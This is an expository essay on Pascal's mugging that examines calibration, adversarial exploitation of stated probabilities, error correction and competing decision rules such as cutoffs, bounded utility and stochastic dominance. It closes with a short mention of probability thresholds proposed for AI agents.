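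Bairaktari and colleagues show that hindsight can mislead at ordinary probabilities too. If a calibrated forecaster never repeats a probability, its record shows substantial regret however long it is, because in hindsight one can pick the best action for each case separately. They propose that the agent round the forecasts before acting, so that many cases share a value. One method they describe rounds down to a multiple of 1/m, where m is about the cube root of the number of forecasts. With a million forecasts, m is 100 and every probability below 1 per cent becomes zero. An agent using this method would refuse Pascal's mugger, but only because the rounding acts as a cutoff for tiny probabilities.

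This method's guarantee also assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, point out that the loss from miscalibration grows in proportion to the payoffs. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most twice the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. If that gap is one in a million, a decision with stakes of 1 loses at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ on average, and one with stakes of 10¹⁸ days could lose up to 2 × 10¹² days on average. To guarantee that Pascal loses no more than one day on average, the gap would have to be at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

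The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound, or even zero. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster says 40 per cent when the right figure is 20 and 60 per cent when it is 80. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50 per cent makes the same choices either way. Bostrom's offer is worth accepting at any probability above 10⁻¹⁸, so Pascal makes the same choice if he says 10⁻¹⁶ when the right figure is 10⁻¹⁷. His error matters only if the right figure is below 10⁻¹⁸.

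### Calibrated overall, wrong about the largest promises

The swap regret result covers decisions in which the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome, so it doesn't cover a mugger who chooses a new payoff each time. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes the same limit on its own guarantees, which apply only when the details of a case affect the loss solely through the prediction.

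Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ to each of a million claims. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary long shots, and 1,000 come from swindlers who never pay.

| | Ordinary claims | Swindlers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 1 | 0 |
| Promised payoff | 10³ | 10¹² |
| Calculated value of each claim | 0.001 | 1 million |
| Calculated value of all claims | 999 | 1 billion |
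| Actual payoff of all claims | 1,000 | 0 |

The agent expected one success and got one, so it is calibrated over the million claims. But it calculated their total value at just over a billion, about a million times the 1,000 they actually paid. If acting on a claim costs 1, the agent accepts all the swindlers' claims and no others, so it pays 1,000 and receives nothing.

A short formula shows where the error comes from. Let V be the promised payoff, p the stated probability, and y the outcome, counted as 1 if the payoff arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Then

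average of V(y − p) = average of V × average of (y − p) + covariance of V and (y − p)

The left-hand side is the average difference between a claim's actual payoff and the agent's estimate of its value. Calibration makes the first term on the right zero but does not limit the covariance, which is negative if the agent assigns too high a probability to the claims with the largest promised payoffs. In the example, the covariance is about −1,000 per claim, although the average claim is actually worth 0.001.

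Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, warn about this kind of averaging. A model of disease risk may be calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall record much. They add that a forecaster who always states the overall average is perfectly calibrated. The agent in the example does this by giving the same probability to honest people and swindlers.

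Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which an agent must also be calibrated within each of many groups. If one of the groups is "promises above a billion", the agent in the example fails, since it gives those promises a probability of 10⁻⁶ and none of them is kept. But someone has to choose that group beforehand and collect enough cases. A thousand swindlers are far too few, since by the rule of three it takes about three million broken promises to reject 10⁻⁶. A swindler who knows the groups can also avoid this one by promising just under a billion.

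Calibration doesn't measure errors in the estimated payoff either. A tester records whether the payoff arrives, but not whether it is worth what the agent thought. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023) finds that errors in the value of outcomes can harm decisions more than errors in their probabilities. In some of its cases, misjudged values raised the expected loss to three times the lowest possible. This typically happened when the probability was concentrated on few outcomes, as it is when a mugger will almost certainly not pay.

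### When the agent's choices decide what it observes

An agent could try to correct its probabilities using only the offers it accepts. McMahan and Muralidharan studied this problem at Google in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012). To decide which advertisements to show, the search engine multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the advertiser's bid, which is what a click is worth to the advertiser. Pascal multiplies probability by payoff in the same way.

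One of their examples has two ads that each cost 1 to show. Users click on one of them 70 per cent of the time, and its bid is 4. They click on the other 10 per cent of the time, and its bid is 2. The system can't tell them apart, so it gives both the same prediction:

1. If it predicts 70 per cent, both ads look worth more than 1, so it shows both. Users click 40 per cent of the time.
2. It corrects its prediction to 40 per cent. Now the second ad looks worth only 0.8, so it shows only the first. Users click 70 per cent of the time.
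3. It corrects its prediction to 70 per cent and starts again.

The system never settles, even though it has perfect data at every step. A prediction of 40 per cent is calibrated over both ads, but too low for the one the system shows. It is also the more profitable of the two predictions, because the second ad loses 0.8 on average each time it appears.

In another example, a system earns nothing if it makes the only prediction that is calibrated on the ads it shows. One ad has a bid of 2 and gets a click half the time, 100 ads have a bid of 1.90 and always get a click, and 100 have a bid of 1.80 and never do. If the system predicts 50 per cent for every ad, it shows only the first, for which the prediction is exactly right, and breaks even. If it predicts 54 per cent, it also shows the 100 ads that always get a click and earns 90, but its prediction is now much too low because nearly all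 the ads it shows get a click.

McMahan and Muralidharan show that an agent can be calibrated and also achieve the highest value if, roughly, the bids and search terms contain no information about the click rate that the prediction leaves out. For an agent facing muggers, this means the size of a promise must contain no information about whether the mugger will pay beyond what the agent's estimate already includes. The swindlers in the earlier example violate that condition, because the large promise that leads the agent to accept an offer is also the sign that the offer is worthless.

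In these examples, the agent knows, without random error, the average success rate of whatever it selects, but it selects by payoff within a group it treats as uniform. The optimizer's curse, by contrast, comes from random errors in the estimates.

An agent that estimates tiny probabilities also learns very slowly from its choices. The agent in the example accepts only swindlers' offers, so it would have to pay about three million times before it could reject a probability of 10⁻⁶, and until then it would value each offer at a million.

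### Why the agent would trust its own calibration

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent agent, meaning one whose credences obey the laws of probability, can't notice the danger from its own point of view. Dawid's forecaster makes a prediction each day and learns the outcome before making the next one. A coherent forecaster of this kind must be certain that its predictions will match the frequencies in the long run. This applies to any selection of days, as long as the choice to include a day doesn't depend on that day's outcome.

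The selection may depend on anything the forecaster already knows, including the forecast itself and the size of a promise. So a coherent agent that has taken the promise into account expects to be calibrated on the offers it accepts. If muggers who promise a lot keep their promises less often than it predicts, it will attribute the broken promises to bad luck.

Dawid sees this as a problem for the theory, since few forecasters turn out to be well calibrated and no realistic one would be so sure of its own calibration. In his example, a forecaster finds that the temperature was above his median forecast on 80 per cent of a long run of days. A coherent forecaster would have to dismiss even that evidence. Dawid also warns that a forecaster who corrects his overall record may still be wrong on particular selections of days. An agent that is calibrated on everything except large promises is in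 the same position.

A forecaster that is calibrated in the long run can still lose on every offer. One rule that Dawid discusses gives the next event a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r successes in n trials. Suppose Pascal applies it to muggers, none of whom ever pays. After n muggers, he gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) probability of paying. His first million forecasts average about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the average keeps falling towards zero, the correct value.

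But each mugger can ask for Pascal's current probability and promise 2(n + 2) days. Pascal then values every offer at two days and hands over a wallet worth one day. After a million muggers, he has given up a million days, expected two million in return, and received none. The errors in his probabilities shrink toward zero, but the promises grow just as fast, so the error in each expected value stays at two days.

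Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes an opponent who controls the outcomes instead of the payoffs. If it snows whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50 per cent and stays dry otherwise, no forecaster who states a probability each day can be calibrated on both the low-forecast and the high-forecast days. Belot also proves that any given forecaster fails to be calibrated on sequences of weather that are typical in a topological sense. Yet a Bayesian forecaster gives those sequences a total probability of zero.

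Typical in this sense doesn't mean likely. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but a mugger asks Pascal how likely he thinks the payoff is before making the offer. If the mugger is a swindler, all he can do is withhold the payoff, which can make Pascal's probability too high but never too low.

### Planning for a mistaken estimate

An agent that knows it makes mistakes can plan for them before the next mugger appears. Russell develops this idea in a dialogue, a draft dated August 2022. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him about a gang that asks people for their probabilities and then names a reward large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Pascal replies that he would be glad to meet another member of the gang. Arnauld asks him to decide now what he will do tomorrow, allowing for errors in the probability he will estimate on the spot.

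They begin with two kinds of mugger, equally common. A correct reading of the evidence gives a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of honesty for one kind and 10⁻²⁰ for the other. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he says "10⁻¹⁶" or "10⁻²⁰" at random. The mugger hears his estimate and promises just enough days to make the offer worth 1.5 by Pascal's calculation.

Whatever Pascal says, the average probability is ½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The value of the offer is therefore very different from 1.5:

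| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Value by his estimate | Value at the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest, which he finds bizarre. In this model, both groups are equally likely to pay out, but the muggers who seem less honest promise 10,000 times as much to make up for his low estimate of that likelihood.

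His estimates average out to the correct probability over all muggers, but they are not calibrated, because the higher one is twice what it should be and the lower one is 5,000 times too low. Pascal points out that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and always say 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. He would then be calibrated, and every offer that looked worth 1.5 would be worth 1.5. He would also hand over his wallet every time, because the only offers he had a reason to refuse were those he had overestimated, and calibration removes that reason.

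The planned refusal gives little protection. Halving the value of an offer stops a mugger who promises a 50 per cent return, but Bostrom's mugger promised a hundredfold return, and half of that is still worth far more than the wallet.

### The same plan in log odds

Arnauld then suggests a model in which Pascal's errors are larger and his estimates are informative. The correct log odds vary from mugger to mugger along a bell curve with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2. Pascal's estimate equals the correct log odds plus an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, so he is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

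His estimates are therefore unbiased in log odds but too high on average as probabilities, because an upward error in log odds raises a small probability by more than an equal downward error lowers it. Arnauld concludes that Pascal should expect to overestimate very small probabilities and plan to scale his estimates down.

That conclusion holds for a fixed correct probability, but Pascal, like Karnofsky's donors, knows only the estimate. *The bias-variance tradeoff*, a post on a statistics blog, makes this objection to the idea of bias, which assumes a true value that nobody knows. Pascal is calibrated if each estimate he gives equals the average correct probability among the muggers to whom he gives it.

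Shrinkage provides it. Let x be the log odds he estimates. The prior has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 9, so the corrected log odds keep 4/(4 + 9) = 4/13 of the distance between x and −16. They still have a variance of 4 × 9/13, or about 2.77. As with any bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this spread puts the average probability above the median, here by 1.151 × 2.77 = 3.19 orders of magnitude. For such small probabilities, log odds and the logarithm of the probability are practically the same, so

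log₁₀ of the corrected probability = −16 + (4/13)(x + 16) + 3.19

For an estimate of 10⁻¹², this gives −16 + 1.23 + 3.19 = −11.58, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Pascal should raise his estimate by a factor of 2.6. The draft has Arnauld telling him to cut it by a factor of 225. Its other figures also differ from what the formula gives:

| Pascal's estimate | Correction in the draft | Correction from the model as stated | Same model, with a standard deviation of 1 for the prior |
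|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | cut by about 5,000 | cut by about 9 | cut by about 23,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | cut by 225 | raise by 2.6 | cut by about 370 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | raise by about 1,500 | raise by about 900,000 | raise by about 43,000 |

All three of the draft's figures would be roughly right if the last term in the formula were 0.42 instead of 3.19. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the footnote has "TODO" in place of the code's address.

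The recalculation weakens the protection Arnauld offers. By the draft's figures, when Pascal's estimate is 10⁻¹², he should refuse a hundredfold return and accept a thousandfold one. By the model as stated, he should accept even an offer he values at 0.4 days, because its corrected value is just over one day. If his estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, the correction multiplies it by about 1,500, and Bostrom's offer is worth about 150,000 days instead of 100.

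Correction moves every estimate towards the average probability under the prior, which is 10^(−16 + 1.151 × 4), or about 4 × 10⁻¹². Pascal should therefore cut any estimate above that figure and raise any below it. A 5,000-fold cut would be justified only if his estimate were about one in a million.

Arnauld is still right that Pascal overestimates on average. Across all muggers, the average of Pascal's uncorrected estimates is about two million times the average of the correct probabilities. But nearly all of that excess comes from a few enormous mistakes, such as when Pascal puts the chance that a mugger is honest above 50 per cent, which happens in about one estimate in 220,000. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ is not one of those mistakes, so the average overestimate is no reason to lower it.

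The result also depends heavily on the prior, as the last column of the table shows. To know whether to raise or lower his estimate, he would need to know how much muggers' honesty varies at probabilities nobody can measure.

### What remains after the correction

Whatever the numbers are, the correction multiplies each estimate by a finite factor. Arnauld admits that this only changes how large a payoff must be to justify paying. If Pascal plans to cut an estimate of one in a million by a factor of about 5,000, the mugger needs to promise a return of more than 5,000 times the wallet. If Pascal's estimates have larger errors, he needs to cut unusually high ones by more, but the mugger can always promise a larger return.

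A finite correction can still help an agent that nobody is trying to rob. Russell has Arnauld imagine twenty-first-century people choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project to build "magical machines". Nobody adjusts the machines' payoff to match these people's estimates. If the machines look 100 times better than the nets, but their estimated probability of success is 5,000 times too high, correcting it makes them 50 times worse than the nets. However, the people would need a prior for such projects, and the prior for muggers may not help them set it.

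The correction also makes very low estimates less useful as a defence, because it allows for excessive scepticism. Suppose Pascal meets someone so suspicious that he puts the chance that the person is honest at 10⁻²⁰. Under the model as stated, he should treat this mainly as a sign that his estimate is too low, and raise it to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. An offer that he valued at a thousandth of a day is then worth about 900 days.

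Pascal proposes to treat his own estimate as evidence and replace it with the corrected probability. Arnauld objects that Pascal might make a mistake in that step too. He would then need to correct the correction, and so on, which Arnauld says would leave him back where he began.

Each new doubt in this regress can raise the answer as well as make it less certain. Suppose Pascal thinks the prior's standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An estimate of 10⁻¹² is almost equally probable under both, so it doesn't help him choose. If the standard deviation is 1, he should cut his estimate by a factor of 370, to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. If it is 2, he should raise it to 2.6 × 10⁻¹². The average is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², slightly higher than his original estimate.

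Pascal responds to the regress by saying that some rules are too simple to get wrong. If his impressions are worthless, he only has to keep the probability he started with, and he trusts himself to do that. Arnauld accepts this for the two kinds of mugger, but says that Pascal has some ability to judge people, so he ought to give their appearance some weight and may misjudge how much. Pascal could still ignore appearances and give every mugger the prior's average of 4 × 10⁻¹². If the prior is right, that rule is perfectly calibrated and needs no correction, but any mugger who learns of it can get the wallet by promising more than 250 billion days.

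## Choosing a decision rule when the error bars span orders of magnitude

Pascal could also keep his estimates and change the rule he uses to choose based on them. Philosophers and forum writers have proposed several such rules, which lead to different choices for Bostrom's offer of a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day.

### Following the mean

An agent that keeps the standard rule of maximizing expected value accepts the offer. The offer's expected value is 100 days if 10⁻¹⁶ is the mean of Pascal's probability estimate, and about 4 million days if 10⁻¹⁶ is the median of a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

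The best case for the rule comes from small everyday risks. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill says he wears a seat belt even for a one-mile drive. He puts the chance of dying on such a drive at about one in 300 million. At the earlier rate of $25 for avoiding a one in a million chance of death, avoiding that risk is worth about 8 cents. If the belt halves the risk and takes two seconds to fasten, the effort is worth about $75 an hour.

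Voting is similar. MacAskill's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, says a single vote may have a one in 10 million chance of swinging a close election in a very large country. If the better government is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, that vote is worth $1,000. In a country ten times larger, the chance might be ten times smaller but the stakes ten times higher, so the vote would be worth the same. A very small probability can therefore deserve attention if there is good evidence for it, such as crash statistics or past elections.

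MacAskill says philosophers have no good answer to how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value, but he thinks practical decisions rarely raise the problem. He puts the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics this century at about 0.5 per cent. One person's work is much less likely than that to prevent extinction, so he suggests estimating the whole group's chance of success and then one person's share of it. This approach doesn't justify giving a wallet to Pascal's mugger, because about 10¹⁵ people would have to hand over their wallets for a 10 per cent chance that even one of them gets the promised reward.

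*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a forum post that replies to the interview, recommends taking a long shot if it really has the stated probability, but adds that in practice one would almost never be confident of this, because the action may not make the outcome any more likely. But an agent that follows the mean doesn't need to be confident. If Pascal is 99 per cent sure that paying makes no difference, the offer is still worth 1 per cent of 100 days, which is what his wallet is worth. If the mugger then promises ten times as much, the mean favours paying.

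*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) gives an example of where the rule can lead. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. The passage Tarsney quotes from Bostrom gives 10²⁰, an error of ten orders of magnitude that doesn't affect the conclusion, because both figures far exceed the number of people alive.

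Tarsney also finds the two standard arguments for the rule too weak to require such choices. The first is that the rule does best over an infinitely long run of gambles, which nobody faces. The second is that the rule follows from axioms about consistent preferences, but those axioms only require an agent to maximize the average of some utility function, which doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of lives or days.

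### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

The philosopher Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He said that people have only one life, so they have good reason to avoid a choice that will probably make it go badly, even if its expected value is high. With a cutoff of one in a billion, Pascal would refuse the mugger's offer, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, however many days the mugger added.

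*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post by Kaj Sotala, proposes ignoring a probability if the event would be expected to happen less than once in a lifetime of similar gambles. Expected value is a good guide when someone takes enough gambles to end up near the average, but Pascal could never take enough offers like the mugger's to do that.

He admits that this cutoff is probably too high, because it would mean not wearing a seat belt. MacAskill and Wiblin put the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at roughly half a per cent, or 0.005 expected deaths. Lowering the cutoff from one expected event to 0.001 would justify wearing one. But a commenter on the post objects that choosing a cutoff because it gives the right answers only defines the problem away.

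The effect of any probability cutoff also depends on how the agent divides up a risk. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a century has about a 1 in 5.26 billion chance of happening in any given minute. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a billion and decides each minute whether to take precautions for that minute. It will never take them, although it would take the 1 in 100 risk seriously if it decided once for the whole century.

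The same thing can happen when many people share a task. The philosopher Richard Chappell imagines a billion people who can each do something with an independent one in a billion chance of stopping an asteroid. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts, even though they would have a 63 per cent chance of stopping it if they all did.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a better version of ignoring small probabilities, called tail discounting. The agent ranks a choice's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at both ends, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. If an unhealthy diet adds an independent one in a million risk of each of a million diseases, the agent can't dismiss the diseases one by one, because the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent. But tail discounting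 doesn't settle whether a century of protection is one choice or 52.6 million one-minute choices.

Tail discounting also gives strange results near the cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas point out that improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cutoff would be no better than improving one life with a probability just above it. Wide error bars make this worse. If the cutoff is 10⁻¹³, Pascal's median of 10⁻¹⁶ falls below it but his mean of 4 × 10⁻¹² falls above it, so he would have to choose which one to use.

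A cutoff is easier to defend if it applies only to probabilities that we can't estimate precisely from the evidence. It wouldn't apply to a fair lottery, where the chance of winning is known. It would let Pascal ignore the mugger, because he can't tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁹. But the same rule could lead him to ignore serious risks. If a new technology's chance of causing a disaster is somewhere between 0.01 and 10 per cent, the error bars also span three orders of magnitude, and it would be foolish to treat the chance as zero.

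### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

An agent can instead put an upper bound on utility. Suppose Pascal values x extra days at

u(x) = B × (1 − e^(−x/B))

where B, the most that any number of days can be worth, is a million. He then values an ordinary lifetime of 30,000 days at 29,554, so the bound hardly affects his everyday choices. But he values 10¹⁸ days at only a million, which makes the mugger's offer worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ days, or about nine millionths of a second. The mugger can't improve it by promising more.

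This rule works well even with wide error bars. If Pascal uses his mean of 4 × 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is still worth only about a third of a second. He only needs to know whether the probability is above one in a million, because below that no promise is worth his wallet. A tester might be able to check an estimate of about one in a million, unlike one of 10⁻¹⁶.

A bounded function can also rank guaranteed outcomes in the same order as an unbounded one. In this example, more days are always better, however many Pascal already has. The bound changes only how much risk he will accept to get them.

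The cost appears when the probabilities are ordinary but the payoffs are huge. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 2 hours of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the upper limit, the agent prefers Bet A, giving up an even chance of living 10⁷⁰ times longer to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery. A bound on how bad things can get has a similar effect. If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people for a year is close to the lower limit, the agent will accept an even chance that 10⁸⁰ people suffer instead, in return for an even chance that one person has a second enjoyable day.

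Bounded utility can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was terrible. If the past was good, total value is already near its upper limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An agent may therefore prefer to help a few people in the unlikely case that the past was terrible, because only then would value be far enough below the limit to increase much.

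Someone also has to choose the bound, B. If B were 10¹⁸ instead of a million, the mugger's offer would be worth 63 days and Pascal would pay. He has no obvious evidence for one value over the other, but he can at least choose before he meets a mugger.

### Letting opposite possibilities cancel

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) tries to rescue Pascal without changing the standard decision rule. In its continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal first puts the chance of receiving a promised x days at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). This chance falls as x grows, so no single promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. Pascal had also put the chance of hearing a promise of x days at 1/2ˣ. The mugger replies that for any x days he might promise, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same, so the two factors cancel and the total expected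 value grows without limit. A credence that falls even faster would solve this, but Pascal's only reason to choose it is that it lets him keep his wallet.

A stranger then points out that another mugger might reward Pascal for refusing. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the objection to Pascal's Wager that there could be many gods with conflicting demands. They argue that for each unlikely reward Pascal might get by paying, there is an equally likely and equally large reward he might get by refusing. The mugger mentioned only the rewards for paying. Once Pascal counts both, the 10¹⁸ days cancel out, and the remaining difference is that paying loses him his wallet.

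This approach avoids the partition problem because it doesn't ignore a probability just for being small. The mugger in the dialogue points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of countless moments in the next few seconds, each with a negligible chance. Stepping away lowers every one of those chances, so nothing cancels them and Pascal should do it. Hiller and Hasan treat the small harm from a car's emissions the same way, since driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better.

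*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* proposes a similar test. In one of its examples, a prophet who has never been wrong says that a country will explode unless everyone stamps the correct foot at the same time. Stamping the left foot is as likely to destroy the country as to save it, so the post recommends ignoring a politician who campaigns for the left foot. But it would be worth asking the prophet which foot is correct. An agent can therefore have a strong reason to investigate a possibility even when it has no reason to act on it.

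As with the dropped pencil, this approach is weak because the two sides have to match almost exactly. A commenter on the post notes that some philosophers think hearing someone assert a claim is always some reason to believe it. Pascal can't be certain that they are wrong, so he should find the mugger he can hear slightly more credible than the ones he imagines. Hiller and Hasan reply that someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet, so the request gives Pascal no reason to favour paying.

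Wide error bars make it easier to believe that Pascal can't tell which choice is likelier to bring the reward, but they also increase the effect of a slight leaning either way. Suppose he thinks one choice has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of bringing the reward and the other a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but doesn't know which is which. If he considers both possibilities equally likely, the average difference is zero and he keeps his wallet. If he is 51 per cent confident that paying is the better choice, the average difference is 0.02 × 10⁻¹⁶, and paying is worth 2 days more than refusing. If the higher chance is 10⁻¹² instead, the same confidence makes paying worth 20,000 days more.

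Pascal can't show by measurement that the two sides are equal to within the 1 per cent he needs. He has to argue that his evidence is perfectly neutral between them, just as it is neutral on whether the number of people born in 1984 was even or odd. That is plausible for a mugger, who is trying to get a wallet, but less plausible for a project whose members are trying to bring about the large payoff. In his interview, MacAskill argues that people who aim at a goal and reason carefully about it usually make it more likely.

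### Choosing only what the background requires

Tarsney's own rule requires an agent to avoid an option only if another option stochastically dominates it. Option O stochastically dominates option P if O is at least as likely as P to yield x or more for every payoff x, and more likely for at least one x. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Both have a 50 per cent chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

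Taken alone, this rule is so weak that it doesn't require someone to prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 per cent chance of saving 10. Tarsney proposes that the agent compare total outcomes, including everything of value that doesn't depend on the choice. The agent is usually very uncertain about that background, and adding the same uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other.

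Suppose Pascal's background follows a Laplace distribution, one of Tarsney's examples, in which the chance of a total more than x days below the centre is ½e^(−x/ρ). The scale ρ measures how uncertain he is. Consider the chance that his total falls below some very low level. If he pays one day for a probability p of receiving V days, he probably ends up one day worse off, which multiplies that chance by e^(1/ρ). If he wins, he is V − 1 days better off, which multiplies it by e^(−(V−1)/ρ). Paying dominates refusing only if the average multiplier is at most 1:

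(1 − p)e^(1/ρ) + pe^(−(V−1)/ρ) ≤ 1

For the coin bet that costs 1 and pays 3 on heads, this holds if ρ is at least 2.1 days. For the mugger's offer, the second term is negligible, so ρ must be at least 1/p = 10¹⁶ days. In both cases, paying dominates refusing once ρ reaches the threshold. The mugger can't lower his threshold by promising more.

If Pascal cares only about his own life, he might be uncertain by tens of thousands of days, so he has to accept the coin bet but may refuse the mugger. If he cares about everyone's happy days, he may have to pay. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had about 10¹⁵ days in total, and the future could be much longer than the past, so his uncertainty is quite possibly on the scale of 10¹⁶ days. Tarsney says such background uncertainty looks unavoidable for anyone who counts the total value in the world.

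The rule requires two uncertain estimates, a probability and a scale, instead of one. If Pascal uses his mean of 4 × 10⁻¹² for the probability, the scale at which he has to pay falls from 10¹⁶ to 2.5 × 10¹¹ days, and his estimate of the scale may itself be wrong by orders of magnitude. Even when neither option dominates, he learns only that he may either keep his wallet or hand it over.

### A chain of bets that every rule handles badly

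Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain payoff and any probability, however small, the theory prefers that probability of some larger finite payoff.
- **Timidity.** At some point, the theory doesn't favour giving up even a tiny share of the probability for any finite increase in the payoff.
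- **Non-transitivity.** The theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

In one thought experiment, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999.

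| Trades accepted | Years promised | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 36,823 | 10³⁶⁸²³ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies at once. If every ticket is better than the one before, then by transitivity the last is better than the first, and a theory that ranks them this way is reckless. A theory that isn't reckless has to reject at least one of the trades or give up transitivity. A cautious agent could demand more than a tenfold increase in payoff each time, but as long as some finite increase is always enough, a long enough chain of trades still leads the agent to accept an arbitrarily small probability of the payoff.

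The rules stop at very different points:

| Rule | Trades accepted | Chance of getting the years |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the mean | all 50,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| Ignore probabilities below 10⁻⁹ | 20,712 | just above 10⁻⁹ |
| Bound utility at a million days | 5 | 99.5 per cent |
| Stochastic dominance, background scale of 10,000 days | at least 3 | 99.7 per cent after 3 |

The cutoff is an especially poor compromise. The agent gives up a guaranteed year for a chance of about one in a billion, then refuses the next trade, although it is no worse than the previous 20,712. The bounded agent stops at a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years, which seems sensible, but this means turning down a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years. Cancellation doesn't apply here because the odds are known and nothing offsets them, so an agent that relies on it accepts every trade.

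Better error bars can't remove the dilemma, because every probability in the chain is already exact. A perfectly calibrated agent that knew the exact odds would still have to decide where to stop. Better estimates could only help it identify which of the devil's tickets a real offer most resembles.

Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer changes the machine so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 the rest of the time. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. Each change seems clearly worth making, and after 1,000 of them there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and a 90.1 per cent chance of saving none. A timid agent might consider this no better than the original machine,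 but then it must reject at least one of the changes.

A reckless agent has different problems. If it prefers a tiny chance of some finite payoff to a guaranteed year, it should also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff, which is better still. It therefore values any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite certainty. Non-transitive preferences are hardly safer, because an agent that likes each trade but prefers the first ticket to the last might pay a small fee to swap back and then start again.

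Doubt about which rule is right tends to lead to recklessness. Suppose Pascal is 99 per cent confident in his bound of a million days but sees a 1 per cent chance that every day should count equally. If he averages the two views, weighted by his confidence in each, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10²¹ days is worth about 1 per cent of 100,000, or 1,000 days. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent that handles doubt about values by maximizing expected utility must be reckless if it gives recklessness any credence. As with the leverage penalty, Pascal has to be certain of his bound or weigh his doubts in some other way.

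### Thresholds for AI agents

Some of these proposals have reappeared as designs for AI systems. Vipul Razdan's preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* recommends that an AI agent set every probability below a threshold to zero before it calculates. The threshold should be at least the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, for instance because of a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. Razdan suggests that this probability could be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the agent would ignore Bostrom's mugger.

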